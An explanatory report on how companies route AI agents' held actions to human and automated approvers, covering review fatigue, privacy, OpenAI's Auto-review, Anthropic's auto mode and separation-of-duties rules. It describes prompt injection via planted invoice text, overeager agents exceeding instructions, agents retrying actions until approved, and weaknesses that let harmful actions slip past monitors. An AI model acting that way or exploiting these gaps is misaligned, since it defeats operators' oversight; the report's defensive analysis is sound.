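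Confidence is a poor sign that someone has reviewed an agent's work well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

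Knowing about threats doesn't guarantee careful approval either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, did this more often than those who didn't. That knowledge may not have made them less careful, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. These developers were approving their own agents' actions, and a dedicated reviewer might do better.

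### The cost of reviewing 720 actions

If an automated reviewer handles a company's routine requests and leaves 720 held actions a day for people, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 24 hours of work. Volunteers who used the clearest screen took a median of 33 seconds per request. At that pace, the 720 reviews would take under seven hours, but those volunteers still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. At five minutes each, roughly the time Moosmann's analysts had per case, the reviews would take 60 hours.

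If the 720 actions arrived evenly around the clock, one would come in every two minutes, and a single reviewer who never paused could just keep up. Real requests arrive in bursts. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review begins is:

*t* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

Here *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. With two-minute reviews, the average wait is 2 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and 18 minutes when they are busy 90% of it. At 720 actions a day, *u* reaches 1 and the queue grows without limit. Having two reviewers always on duty at that volume cuts the average wait to about 40 seconds, but the company pays for 48 hours of work a day to get 24 hours of review.

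Letting the queue build up would save the company that money, but it would also give tired reviewers a reason to rush. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how the tedium of checking alarms leads to burnout and makes analysts less responsive, though they didn't measure how many attacks analysts miss as a result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's load and tracking how long requests have been waiting and what share of planted errors reviewers catch. When requests exceed the cap, the company can accept delays, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

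The amount of human review needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. If each handled 10,000 tasks, the difference would be 960 reviews, or 32 hours at two minutes per review.

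### When waiting does the damage

A 48,000-euro payment to a supplier can usually wait an hour for approval, but an agent responding to a break-in may have only minutes to act. Suppose an attacker is copying 500 customer records a minute, and the agent proposes to disconnect the server. If the request waits 18 minutes for a reviewer, the attacker copies another 9,000 records.

A hold is worthwhile when the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the waiting. If *p* is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a harmful action and *w* the cost of delaying a legitimate one, the company should hold the action if:

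*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

This leaves out the reviewer's pay. For a first payment of 48,000 euros, if one in 200 such payments is fraudulent and the reviewer catches 80% of fraud, the left side is 192 euros, so the hold is worthwhile if a delay costs less than about 193 euros. For the server, suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, a mistaken disconnection costs 10,000 euros, and each lost record costs one euro. A reviewer with the same catch rate prevents 400 euros of expected loss, but the 18-minute wait adds 8,550 euros, so the agent should immediately disconnect the server and tell someone.

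Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, when attackers broke in to steal customers' card details. Target's new detection software raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The software could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. Many security teams disable automatic responses too, because they have seen too many false alarms to risk software disrupting the business over one.

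Even with a time limit, the company has to decide in advance what happens to each kind of action if nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Refusing is the safe default for the payment, but refusing the server action leaves the attacker connected.

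An agent's emergency powers also need narrow limits. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at a networking company, imagines an agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. without asking anyone. The logs show the repair the next morning, but not three other changes that were broader than anyone intended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the results alone. A company could let an agent disconnect one server without approval but hold any further change, so that a reviewer can still prevent the worst mistakes.

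### When the company gains and the user loses

The operator's reviewers are supposed to protect the operator, which doesn't always protect the user. Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to report two weeks of sick leave and attaches a doctor's letter. The agent proposes to file the letter in a folder that the employee's manager can open. A security reviewer sees an approved folder on a company system and releases the action. The company learns the diagnosis, which may help it plan but may also lose the employee a promotion.

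The reviewer may have followed every company rule. Hossain and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy according to which sharing information is acceptable only if it suits the context, even if the data and the recipient are each acceptable alone. An occupational doctor may need the diagnosis, but the manager may need only the dates. The company can permit the use of its own folder, but it can't decide for the employee that they are willing to reveal an illness.

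Such an action needs both the user's consent and the operator's approval, so either can stop it. The consent request should show the user exactly what the agent will send and who will be able to read it, and offer an alternative such as sending only the dates.

An employee who fears for their job may agree to almost anything their employer asks, so companies also need rules against collecting some information even when staff consent. Some actions can't depend on consent at all. If the company suspects the accounts employee of inventing a supplier, asking their permission to send the payment records to an investigator would warn them. The user's consent matters most when an action exposes their private information or puts their own money or interests at risk. The 48,000 euros belong to the company, so the payment needs approval from someone with the authority to spend them, not the employee's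 personal consent.

Customers face the same conflict with the companies that supply their agents. Suppose a shopping agent has a record that its user would pay up to 900 euros for a laptop, and it proposes to share that limit with a seller who pays the operator a fee for each sale. The user might then pay 100 euros more than necessary, but the operator's reviewer would have little incentive to object.

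### The privacy cost of review

A reviewer who sees more of a task can judge it better, but the user then has less privacy. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "the more they share, the better a job we can do." Another said analysts may never see a customer's classified network diagrams, which makes alarms harder to check.

For the payment to the new supplier, a reviewer needs the invoice, the stored call, the employee's instruction and some evidence about the supplier. They don't need the rest of the employee's conversation with the agent, which might include a complaint about a colleague or a question about parental leave. The company can show reviewers only the relevant evidence at first, require a reason before they open more, and keep a log of what they read. Employees should also know beforehand that someone may read their requests, because a person who expects privacy may tell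 an agent things they would never tell the security team.

Removing names can sometimes help. Moosmann and colleagues anonymised user identifiers and customer data in their alarms, and the analysts still classified most of them correctly. The researchers didn't compare this with results on the original data, so the anonymisation may have made the task harder. Anonymisation also can't hide details the reviewer has to check. Someone verifying a payment needs the real name and account number, and someone deciding whether an agent should send a medical letter may have to know what the letter reveals.

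People who use agents at home usually have no employer or security team to act as a second approver. The only available reviewer may be the AI provider, whose staff would then read requests to message a divorce lawyer, book a clinic appointment or move savings out of a joint account. They would know little about the user's life and could misjudge an ordinary request. The provider may also have its own use for what it learns, so its access should be limited to review.

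The user could instead name a friend or relative to approve large payments. This would keep the provider out of the approval and might protect someone whom a fraudster has deceived, but it would let the friend or relative see the user's finances and have some control over them. The arrangement would suit some people but endanger others, such as a person whose partner controls their money, so users should be able to choose it freely and reverse it easily.

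There are too many consumer requests for human reviewers to check most of them. If a provider had a million users with one held action each per day, two-minute reviews would take about 33,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A provider that wants a second opinion on every request has to use software, which, like a human reviewer, has to process the user's private task to judge the request.

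## Automated reviewers as approvers

An automated reviewer can check a held action within seconds at any hour, without the fatigue a person would feel after fifty requests. Before letting one approve actions, a company has to decide whether it will act for the user or the operator. Some automated reviewers predict what the user would allow, while others apply the operator's policy. Both kinds usually approve an honest user's sensible request, so the difference is easy to overlook.

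Whether an automated reviewer predicts the user's answer or applies the company's policy matters when the user is dishonest. Suppose an accounts employee asks an agent to pay 48,000 euros to a new supplier that the employee secretly owns. The more accurately a reviewer predicts the employee's answer, the more likely it is to approve the payment, because the employee wants the money to go out. A reviewer that applies the company's policy can refuse the payment if the policy relies on evidence the employee can't fake, such as a delivery record from the warehouse. If the policy only sets a ceiling of 50,000 euros, this reviewer will approve the theft too.

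Prediction is more useful when the employee doesn't want the payment. Hidden text in an invoice might direct the money to a country where the company has never paid anyone, or a thief using the employee's login might ask for ten payments at midnight. The employee's past decisions would suggest refusing both.

### Predicting the user's decision

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well software can predict people's choices about sharing personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, such as a passport number for a flight booking, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A language model then predicted their choices from their earlier answers, some personal details and the answers of people with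 similar preferences.

The researchers tested the predictions on 7,563 answers in which people had chosen "always" or "never". The model got 85.1% right. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share, and withheld 14.8% of the data they were always willing to share. That is about 47 unwanted disclosures and 103 needless refusals per 1,000 such decisions.

People chose "always" in 69% of these answers, so a program that approved everything would have been 69% accurate. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was 66.9% accurate, although it matched most of the refusals. Giving it the person's answers from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

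The software counts as wrong only when its prediction differs from the person's decision, so a correct prediction can still cause harm. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and software that predicted their decisions perfectly would have shared it in those same cases.

The model also did worse in finance tasks, where it withheld 28.3% of the data that people would have shared. For payment details, it withheld 87.5%. Withholding too much is safer than sharing too much, but an agent that can't use a payment card can't buy anything. When Wu and colleagues kept only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only about a quarter of the requests. Prediction might therefore spare people some easy questions. It helps less with the payment to the new supplier, because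 the employee's past answers contain no facts about that supplier.

### Auto-review, step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic have built automated reviewers that combine the two approaches by considering what the user asked for and applying a security policy. OpenAI released its version for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that OpenAI built it partly because of what users did to avoid approval requests.

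By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files in one folder and run local commands but can't use the network. Anything else needs approval. Some users got tired of the requests and gave Codex full access to their computers. Others wrote broad standing permissions. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which approved in advance any Python program Codex might run, even though nobody had seen it.

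Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A dangerous command that matched such a rule would run without review, so auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, ignores the broadest rules while it is on.

The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, sets out what happens to a request:

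1. Codex works in the sandbox, where permitted actions run without review.
2. When an action would cross the boundary, for example by contacting a blocked website or editing a file elsewhere, Codex requests approval.
3. A separate reviewer agent receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, Codex's visible updates and relevant tool results. It doesn't receive Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts but rarely does.
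4. The reviewer considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, and then approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.
5. Codex carries out an approved action. After a refusal, the software tells Codex to find a safer alternative or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route.

Codex stops its current attempt at a task after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. This keeps an agent from submitting variations of an action until the reviewer approves one by mistake.

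### What OpenAI's figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

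In a sample of real requests from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This shows that it rarely gets in the way, but not that it catches harmful actions, since a program that approved everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI also scored the reviewer against users' own approvals, so if a careless user had approved a harmful action, the reviewer would have scored better by approving it too.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on invented cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond its instructions by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included attacks that deleted or altered data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the missed cases too minor to block.

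OpenAI needed synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. But such tests cover only the dangers their designers thought of, and a real attacker can study the reviewer's published code and adapt. OpenAI's staff also mostly understand software and presumably don't want to harm the company, so their requests reveal little about those of a customer who wants an undeserved refund or an employee who is stealing. The figures also don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

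Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review also offers little protection against a model that hides its aims, since that model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

The April figures predate a change OpenAI made to Auto-review. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that an update on 5 August gave it safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

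### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. Other actions generally go to a classifier, a second model that checks them in two passes. The first pass is quick and errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of real overeager ones. The second, slower pass rechecks whatever the first one blocked. Adding it reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions let through to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

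In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, which can overwrite a shared copy of the code, and the classifier treats the request as permission. The accounts employee could cause the same confusion by saying "sort out the new supplier's invoice", which might mean paying it or questioning it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

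Outside researchers tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of what the agent could touch were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.

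Anthropic published newer results in August. It had the classifier judge the same dangerous commands that it showed to 1,053 paid testers, and auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

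| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 128 scenarios with unclear permission | 81% |

The tests used different versions and kinds of cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and 52 actions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, auto mode did much better when the action itself looked dangerous than when the danger depended on what the user had permitted. It may therefore miss harmful actions that look ordinary, such as a payment to a sham supplier.

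Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits, so the classifier might not account for the whole difference. The measure also excludes harm that users explicitly requested, which is the harm a malicious user would cause.

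### When the user explicitly asks for the harmful action

Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them. This is usually right for an honest developer. Someone who tells Codex to delete an old folder doesn't want software to refuse just because deletion is risky. But Auto-review protects the company far less when the user is hostile, because that user can also get some risky actions approved by asking for them.

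The dishonest accounts employee can write, "Pay this supplier 48,000 euros today, to the account on the invoice." The agent proposes that exact payment, so a reviewer comparing it with the user's request finds nothing wrong. A deceived employee would write the same sentence in good faith. But if planted text had changed the account number, the proposed payment would conflict with the employee's instruction, and the reviewer would have a reason to refuse it. A reviewer that relies on the user's wishes therefore protects against a misled agent much better than against a malicious or deceived user.

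The operator's policy can narrow this gap. In Codex, a user can select a refused action and approve it for one more attempt. The request then goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In the accounts department, the policy could bar the reviewer from releasing a first payment to a new supplier on any employee's instruction alone.

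Auto mode has a similar category of "hard denies", which includes sending secrets or code to an outside destination. The classifier should refuse these even if the user asks. But a user can leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the rule restrains a determined employee only if the company also prevents both. Anthropic also warns that a developer's own exception can override some of an organisation's blocks, though not the strictest ones.

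### The objection that both models may fail together

Both companies use one language model to check another, often from the same family. The two models may have learned from similar text and so make the same mistakes. A note on an invoice that leads the agent to use a new account number might also lead the reviewer to approve the change. A reviewer could catch nearly every attack in a general test and still miss many of those that fool the agent, which are the ones it needs to catch.

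In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review. Almost a third as many attacks therefore still succeeded with Auto-review, a far larger share than the 0.7% that the reviewer missed in OpenAI's own synthetic tests.

Shared errors could explain the gap, but so could harder attacks or harmful actions that never reached the reviewer. The test provides almost no evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. None succeeded against the Claude models that used it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

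Defenders of automated review reply that two models are less likely to make the same mistake if they have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training pushes the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval rule as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run and gets no reward for finishing the task.

Giving the models different information helps more directly. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results before the classifier reads the session. The agent's explanations then can't persuade the classifier, and text hidden in a document such as an invoice never reaches it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it could see this material. It missed the fewest when the user's messages were removed too, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

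A classifier protected in this way never reads the invoice, so it can't detect that the account number printed there differs from the one in the payment call. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results, so it could compare the two numbers, but it might also read the hidden instruction.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes software that runs a coding agent's command provisionally and gives the approving model a report of its effects. The report could reveal what an innocent-looking `cargo build` does. The model's instructions are to treat the report, files and commands only as evidence. This is a weaker safeguard than removing the text, since a language model can still mistake evidence for instructions. The method also doesn't suit actions the company can't run provisionally, such as a bank transfer.

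A fixed policy prevents the agent from changing the standard used to judge its actions. Anthropic's instructions to its classifier, for example, require it to judge a command by its real effects, so an agent can't hide a harmful program by saving it to a file and running it later. But a model still has to interpret the policy, and auto mode misread users' consent under these instructions.

These measures reduce shared errors without removing them. Adding another model may not help much either. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests reviewers by keeping an action the same and changing only the evidence about whether it is permitted, so a reviewer can't score well by approving or blocking everything. In one test, adding a second model, Safeguard, after Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests. Comparing account numbers without a language model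 would fail in different ways from the agent and would probably add more protection with less trouble.

### A filter or a second approver

An automated reviewer shouldn't count as the second approver of a payment if it relies on the requester's own instruction, because the requester would in effect supply both approvals. It works better as a filter that can stop a payment or send it to the finance manager for approval. Anthropic's settings can require a person's approval before the agent uploads code changes or proposes adding them to a shared project, even in auto mode. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

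A program that applies only the operator's policy is a better candidate for second approver. The employee must not be able to change the policy, override a refusal or supply the facts used in the decision. For a repeat payment, the program could check the payment against the order, the warehouse's delivery record and an account number the company has already verified. For a first payment to a new supplier, someone still has to establish whether the business is real.

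The company must also choose who receives the filter's doubtful cases. Codex sends them back to the user, which makes sense when the agent may have misunderstood its task. In the accounts department, this would let a dishonest employee decide whether to approve their own suspicious payment.

Even honest users may catch few of the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (about 5%). They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so the ones the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. The company should send doubtful payments to the finance manager instead of the user.

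A good filter also makes harmful requests rarer among those that people see. Suppose 50 of 10,000 held payments are harmful, and the filter stops 90% of those along with 1% of the legitimate ones. The finance manager then receives 5 harmful payments among about 9,855, or roughly one in 2,000 instead of one in 200. People tend to miss what they rarely see, so the manager needs a specific check, such as confirming what the warehouse received.

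## How operators define classes of approver

An operator assigns approvers through routing rules, which determine where the software sends each held action. Each rule names an approver class, a set of people or programs that may approve or reject that kind of action. For example, the class "finance approvers" might contain the finance manager and a deputy. The rule "Send payments to finance" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the software should do if the finance manager requested the payment, or if both approvers are on holiday.

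### The parts of a routing rule

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, showed how software could attach approver roles to the steps of a transaction. Each record carries a list of the steps that people may perform on it and the role that each step requires. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) gives this list for a cheque:

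1. Prepare: clerk
2. Approve: supervisor
3. Issue: clerk

The software requires a different person for every step. When a clerk called Tom prepares the cheque, the software replaces "clerk" with "Tom" in the first line of the list of permissions, and it later blocks Tom from issuing the cheque. By the end, the list records who performed each step.

A held action can carry the same kind of list. A complete rule for it covers the actions concerned, the approver class, the number of approvals, the people excluded, the time limit, what happens if nobody answers, who may override the result and what the log keeps. Its result is therefore more than yes or no. *A Unified Policy Architecture* writes the result as a pair:

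Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ)

Here *q* is the request, Π the company's policies, *d* the decision and Γ a set of duties that come with the decision, such as getting a person's approval or notifying someone.

The software should use fixed facts, such as the tool, the amount and the payee, to determine whether a rule covers an action. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model that has processed the same untrusted material as the request, because planted text could cause it to classify a payment as low-risk. The operator also needs a default for actions that no rule covers. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a specification for connecting agents to business software in which an authorised change becomes a draft for someone to review unless a policy explicitly allows the software to make it immediately.

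An approver class should list roles, so that it still works when someone changes jobs. Roles also make it easy to arrange stand-ins. Sandhu lets a supervisor do a clerk's work during a lunch break, but calls this extremely dangerous unless the software stops the supervisor from approving a voucher they prepared.

For steps that need several approvals, Sandhu uses weighted votes. A payment might need two votes, where a finance approver has one vote and a director has two. A director could then approve the payment alone, which the company may not want. Counting votes also doesn't guarantee that the approvers come from different classes. If a rule accepts any two approvals from a list of users and finance approvers, two users can satisfy it. A rule that requires approval from the user and one finance approver is safer.

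The rule then has to exclude members of the class who shouldn't decide this particular action, starting with the requester, since self-approval would leave one person in control. The software has to identify the person who instructed the agent. If every payment comes from the agent's own account, a check that compares the approver with that account will never find a match, and employees can approve their own requests.

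Sandhu also applies exclusions across related records. A supervisor who opened an account may not approve cheques drawn on it. In the accounts department, whoever added a supplier would likewise be unable to approve payments to it.

Time limits can apply to the approval as well as the request. Suppose the finance manager approves an invoice on Monday for payment on Wednesday, and a colleague pays it by hand on Tuesday. The stored call hasn't changed, but running it would pay the supplier twice. Zhu and colleagues describe an optional safeguard in which the server computes a short fingerprint of the relevant records when the agent proposes the action. The server computes the fingerprint again just before running the action, and cancels the action if the two differ.

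If an unanswered request passes to another reviewer or to management, the same exclusions have to apply to whoever receives it. Otherwise a payment that the finance director requested could time out with the finance manager and go to the director for approval.

Any power to override a refusal should be narrow. OpenAI, for example, limits a Codex user's override to the exact action that the automated reviewer refused.

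OpenPort's log has separate fields for the identity under which the agent acted and the person who approved the action. Comparing the two reveals self-approval, provided the first field names the employee. Zhu and colleagues also recommend saving the policy as it stood when the agent made the request, because the company may change it before anyone investigates. AWS adds the times at which the reviewer received the request and answered it, which help identify approvals made without a proper check. A reviewer who approved a request within four seconds, for example, probably didn't phone the supplier to confirm it.

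### Five rules for the accounts agent

The table gives a small policy for the accounts department, with illustrative amounts and time limits.

| Rule | Action | Who must approve | Who may not | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading invoices | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2 | Paying a known supplier up to 2,000 euros | The user | The agent | Refuse after one day |
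| 3 | Paying a new supplier, or paying anyone more than 2,000 euros | The user and one finance approver | The requester, as the finance approver | Ask another finance approver after one day, refuse after three |
| 4 | Changing a supplier's bank details | One security reviewer | The requester | Keep the old details after three days |
| 5 | Changing the approval rules | Two administrators | The requester, and anyone who makes payments through the agent | Keep the old rules after five days |

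A supplier is "known" if the company has already paid it at the account now on record. A supplier whose bank details change therefore counts as new until the company next pays it under rule 3. If an action fits two rules, the stricter one applies, and the software refuses any action that fits none. In an emergency, a finance director who didn't request the payment may release it alone under rule 3, but nobody may override rules 4 and 5.

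Rules like these send few actions to anyone other than the user. In a hypothetical month of 1,000 actions, the agent might read 700 invoices, make 240 small payments and 45 payments under rule 3, change 14 sets of bank details and propose one new rule. Someone other than the user would decide on the rule 3 payments, the bank detail changes and the new rule, which total 60 actions. At ten minutes each, those decisions would take 10 hours, compared with 167 hours to review all 1,000 actions.

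### How the policy handles the four cases

This is how each rule deals with a malicious user, an impostor, a deceived user and an honest user whose agent has been misled:

| Rule | Malicious user | Impostor | Deceived user | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Misses an employee who collects suppliers' prices | Misses a thief who does the same | Misses an employee who looks up prices for a fraudster | Misses the planted text, which enters here |
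| 2. Small payments | Misses false invoices of up to 2,000 euros each | Stops a thief only if approval needs the employee's own device | Misses small false invoices | Sends payments to an unfamiliar account to rule 3, but misses a wrong amount unless the user notices |
| 3. New or large payments | Stops a sham supplier if the finance approver checks for a delivery | Stops a thief if either approver notices or phones | Stops a sham supplier if the finance approver checks for a delivery | Stops a changed account if either approver compares the numbers |
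| 4. Bank details | Stops a switch to the employee's account if the reviewer phones the supplier | The same | Stops a false "we have changed banks" message in the same way | The same |
| 5. Approval rules | Stops an employee who wants a higher limit | Stops a thief who has only one administrator's login | Misses a false reason that convinces both administrators | Stops an agent from loosening its own limits |

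The 48,000 euro payment falls under rule 3 in all four cases. The finance approver has to do most of the checking in the first three, so the rule should specify what they check, such as the warehouse's delivery record.

Rules 3 and 4 depend on each other. Without rule 4, an employee could change a genuine supplier's account number to their own and wait for the next routine payment. Without rule 3, once a security reviewer had accepted one false change of bank details, the employee alone could approve payments to that account.

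Rule 1 has the weakest protection, because a thief who only wants information never triggers a hold. Letting the agent read without approval is reasonable if it can't send what it reads anywhere. The policy has no rule for emailing a file to an outsider, so the software would refuse. An operator should write a rule for email before giving the agent an email tool.

### What existing mechanisms can express

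Rule 3 is a useful test of real mechanisms because it requires two approver classes and excludes the requester from one of them.

Codex's ordinary settings can't express it. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, the setting for who reviews approval requests accepts two values, the user or the automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that a company's administrators can require automated review or let users choose, and can replace part of the reviewer's policy with their own. They can also forbid particular commands or require approval for them. These controls are enough for rule 2, but the reviewer setting has no option for a colleague. A company could probably add a finance approver through a hook, a script that Codex runs before a command, but the script would have to consult an approval system that the company built itself.

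Claude Code's settings are similar. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* shows administrators how to keep the agent away from certain files, disable the mode that skips approval requests and make the software ignore developers' own permission rules. These settings limit what a developer can approve but don't give the decision to somebody else. Both products began as tools for programmers working on their own computers, where the user is often the right person to ask.

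GitHub, which hosts software projects, has the clearest rule about people who request an agent's work. Its Copilot agent can write code and submit it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that people review before adding it to the project. Copilot is the author of these pull requests, so a rule that barred only the author from approving them would not exclude the person who requested the work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* therefore tells the person reviewing Copilot's work that their approval won't count towards any number of approvals the project requires. Another version of the page specifies that this applies to users who asked Copilot to create the pull request.

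Under GitHub's earlier, stricter rule, people who had assigned a task to Copilot couldn't approve the result at all. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, which gives the older rule, explains that it was meant to ensure an independent review. The newer rule serves that purpose just as well, and it also lets the requester record that the code does what they asked for, while someone else supplies the approval that counts.

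A more recent change makes independence harder to guarantee. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators may let an approval from Copilot's automated reviewer count towards the number of approvals required. This is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

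A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that the same reviewer could now fully review pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. The September announcement makes no exception for these pull requests, although according to Microsoft's page they need human approval. If Copilot's approval counts on them and the project requires only one approval, an employee could have Copilot write and approve a change without a second person reviewing it. An administrator who wants independent approval should require it from a person.

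OpenPort instead separates the agent from the approver. People approve drafts through a separate administrative system, and the agent's credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk change. This would stop a misled agent from approving its own payment, but it wouldn't stop an employee with access to both systems from requesting a payment in one and approving it in the other. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the administrative system is the natural place to add further separation of duties, so the operator would have to write the check that prevents this. OpenPort is a proposed specification with a sample implementation, not an established product, and two of its authors work for the company that maintains it.

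When the user of an interactive application is also the approver, AWS recommends using its Bedrock Agents service to show them the proposed call and let them approve or reject it. For separate reviewers, it recommends Step Functions, a service that can pause a process until an answer arrives from elsewhere.

An operator could easily choose between these by convenience. The accounts agent works through a chat window, so a confirmation in the same window would be simplest to build, but it would leave approval of the 48,000 euro payment to the employee alone. AWS's guidance calls for stricter approval of financial transactions, by one reviewer, by several or through a separate channel, but it doesn't state that the requester can't be one of the reviewers.

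| Mechanism | Who can approve | Treatment of the requester | Can it express rule 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The user or the automated reviewer | Approves by default; administrators can require automated review | Only with the company's own software |
| Claude Code | The user or the classifier | Approves, within limits that administrators set | Only with the company's own software |
| GitHub | Other people, or Copilot if administrators allow it | May approve Copilot's work, but the approval doesn't count | Largely, for changes to code |
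| OpenPort | People with access to the administrative system | Not excluded unless the operator adds a check | Yes, with that check |
| AWS | The end user or separate reviewers | Not excluded unless the operator adds a check | Yes, in a process the operator builds |

### When nobody is eligible

Strict rules can make an action impossible to approve. In computer science, the workflow satisfiability problem is the general problem of determining whether every step in a workflow can be assigned to someone allowed to perform it without breaking the other restrictions on who may do what.

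Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla run a small company, and a supplier changes its bank. Someone must ask the agent to pay the next invoice, a security reviewer must approve the new bank details, and a finance approver must approve the payment. The company requires a different person for each step.

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Request the payment | Ana or Ben |
| Approve the new bank details | Carla |
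| Approve the payment | Ben or Carla |

The company can pay the supplier only if Ana makes the request, Carla approves the bank details and Ben approves the payment. If any of them is away, it can't pay. It also can't pay if Ben makes the request, even when all three are present, because Carla would then have to take both remaining steps.

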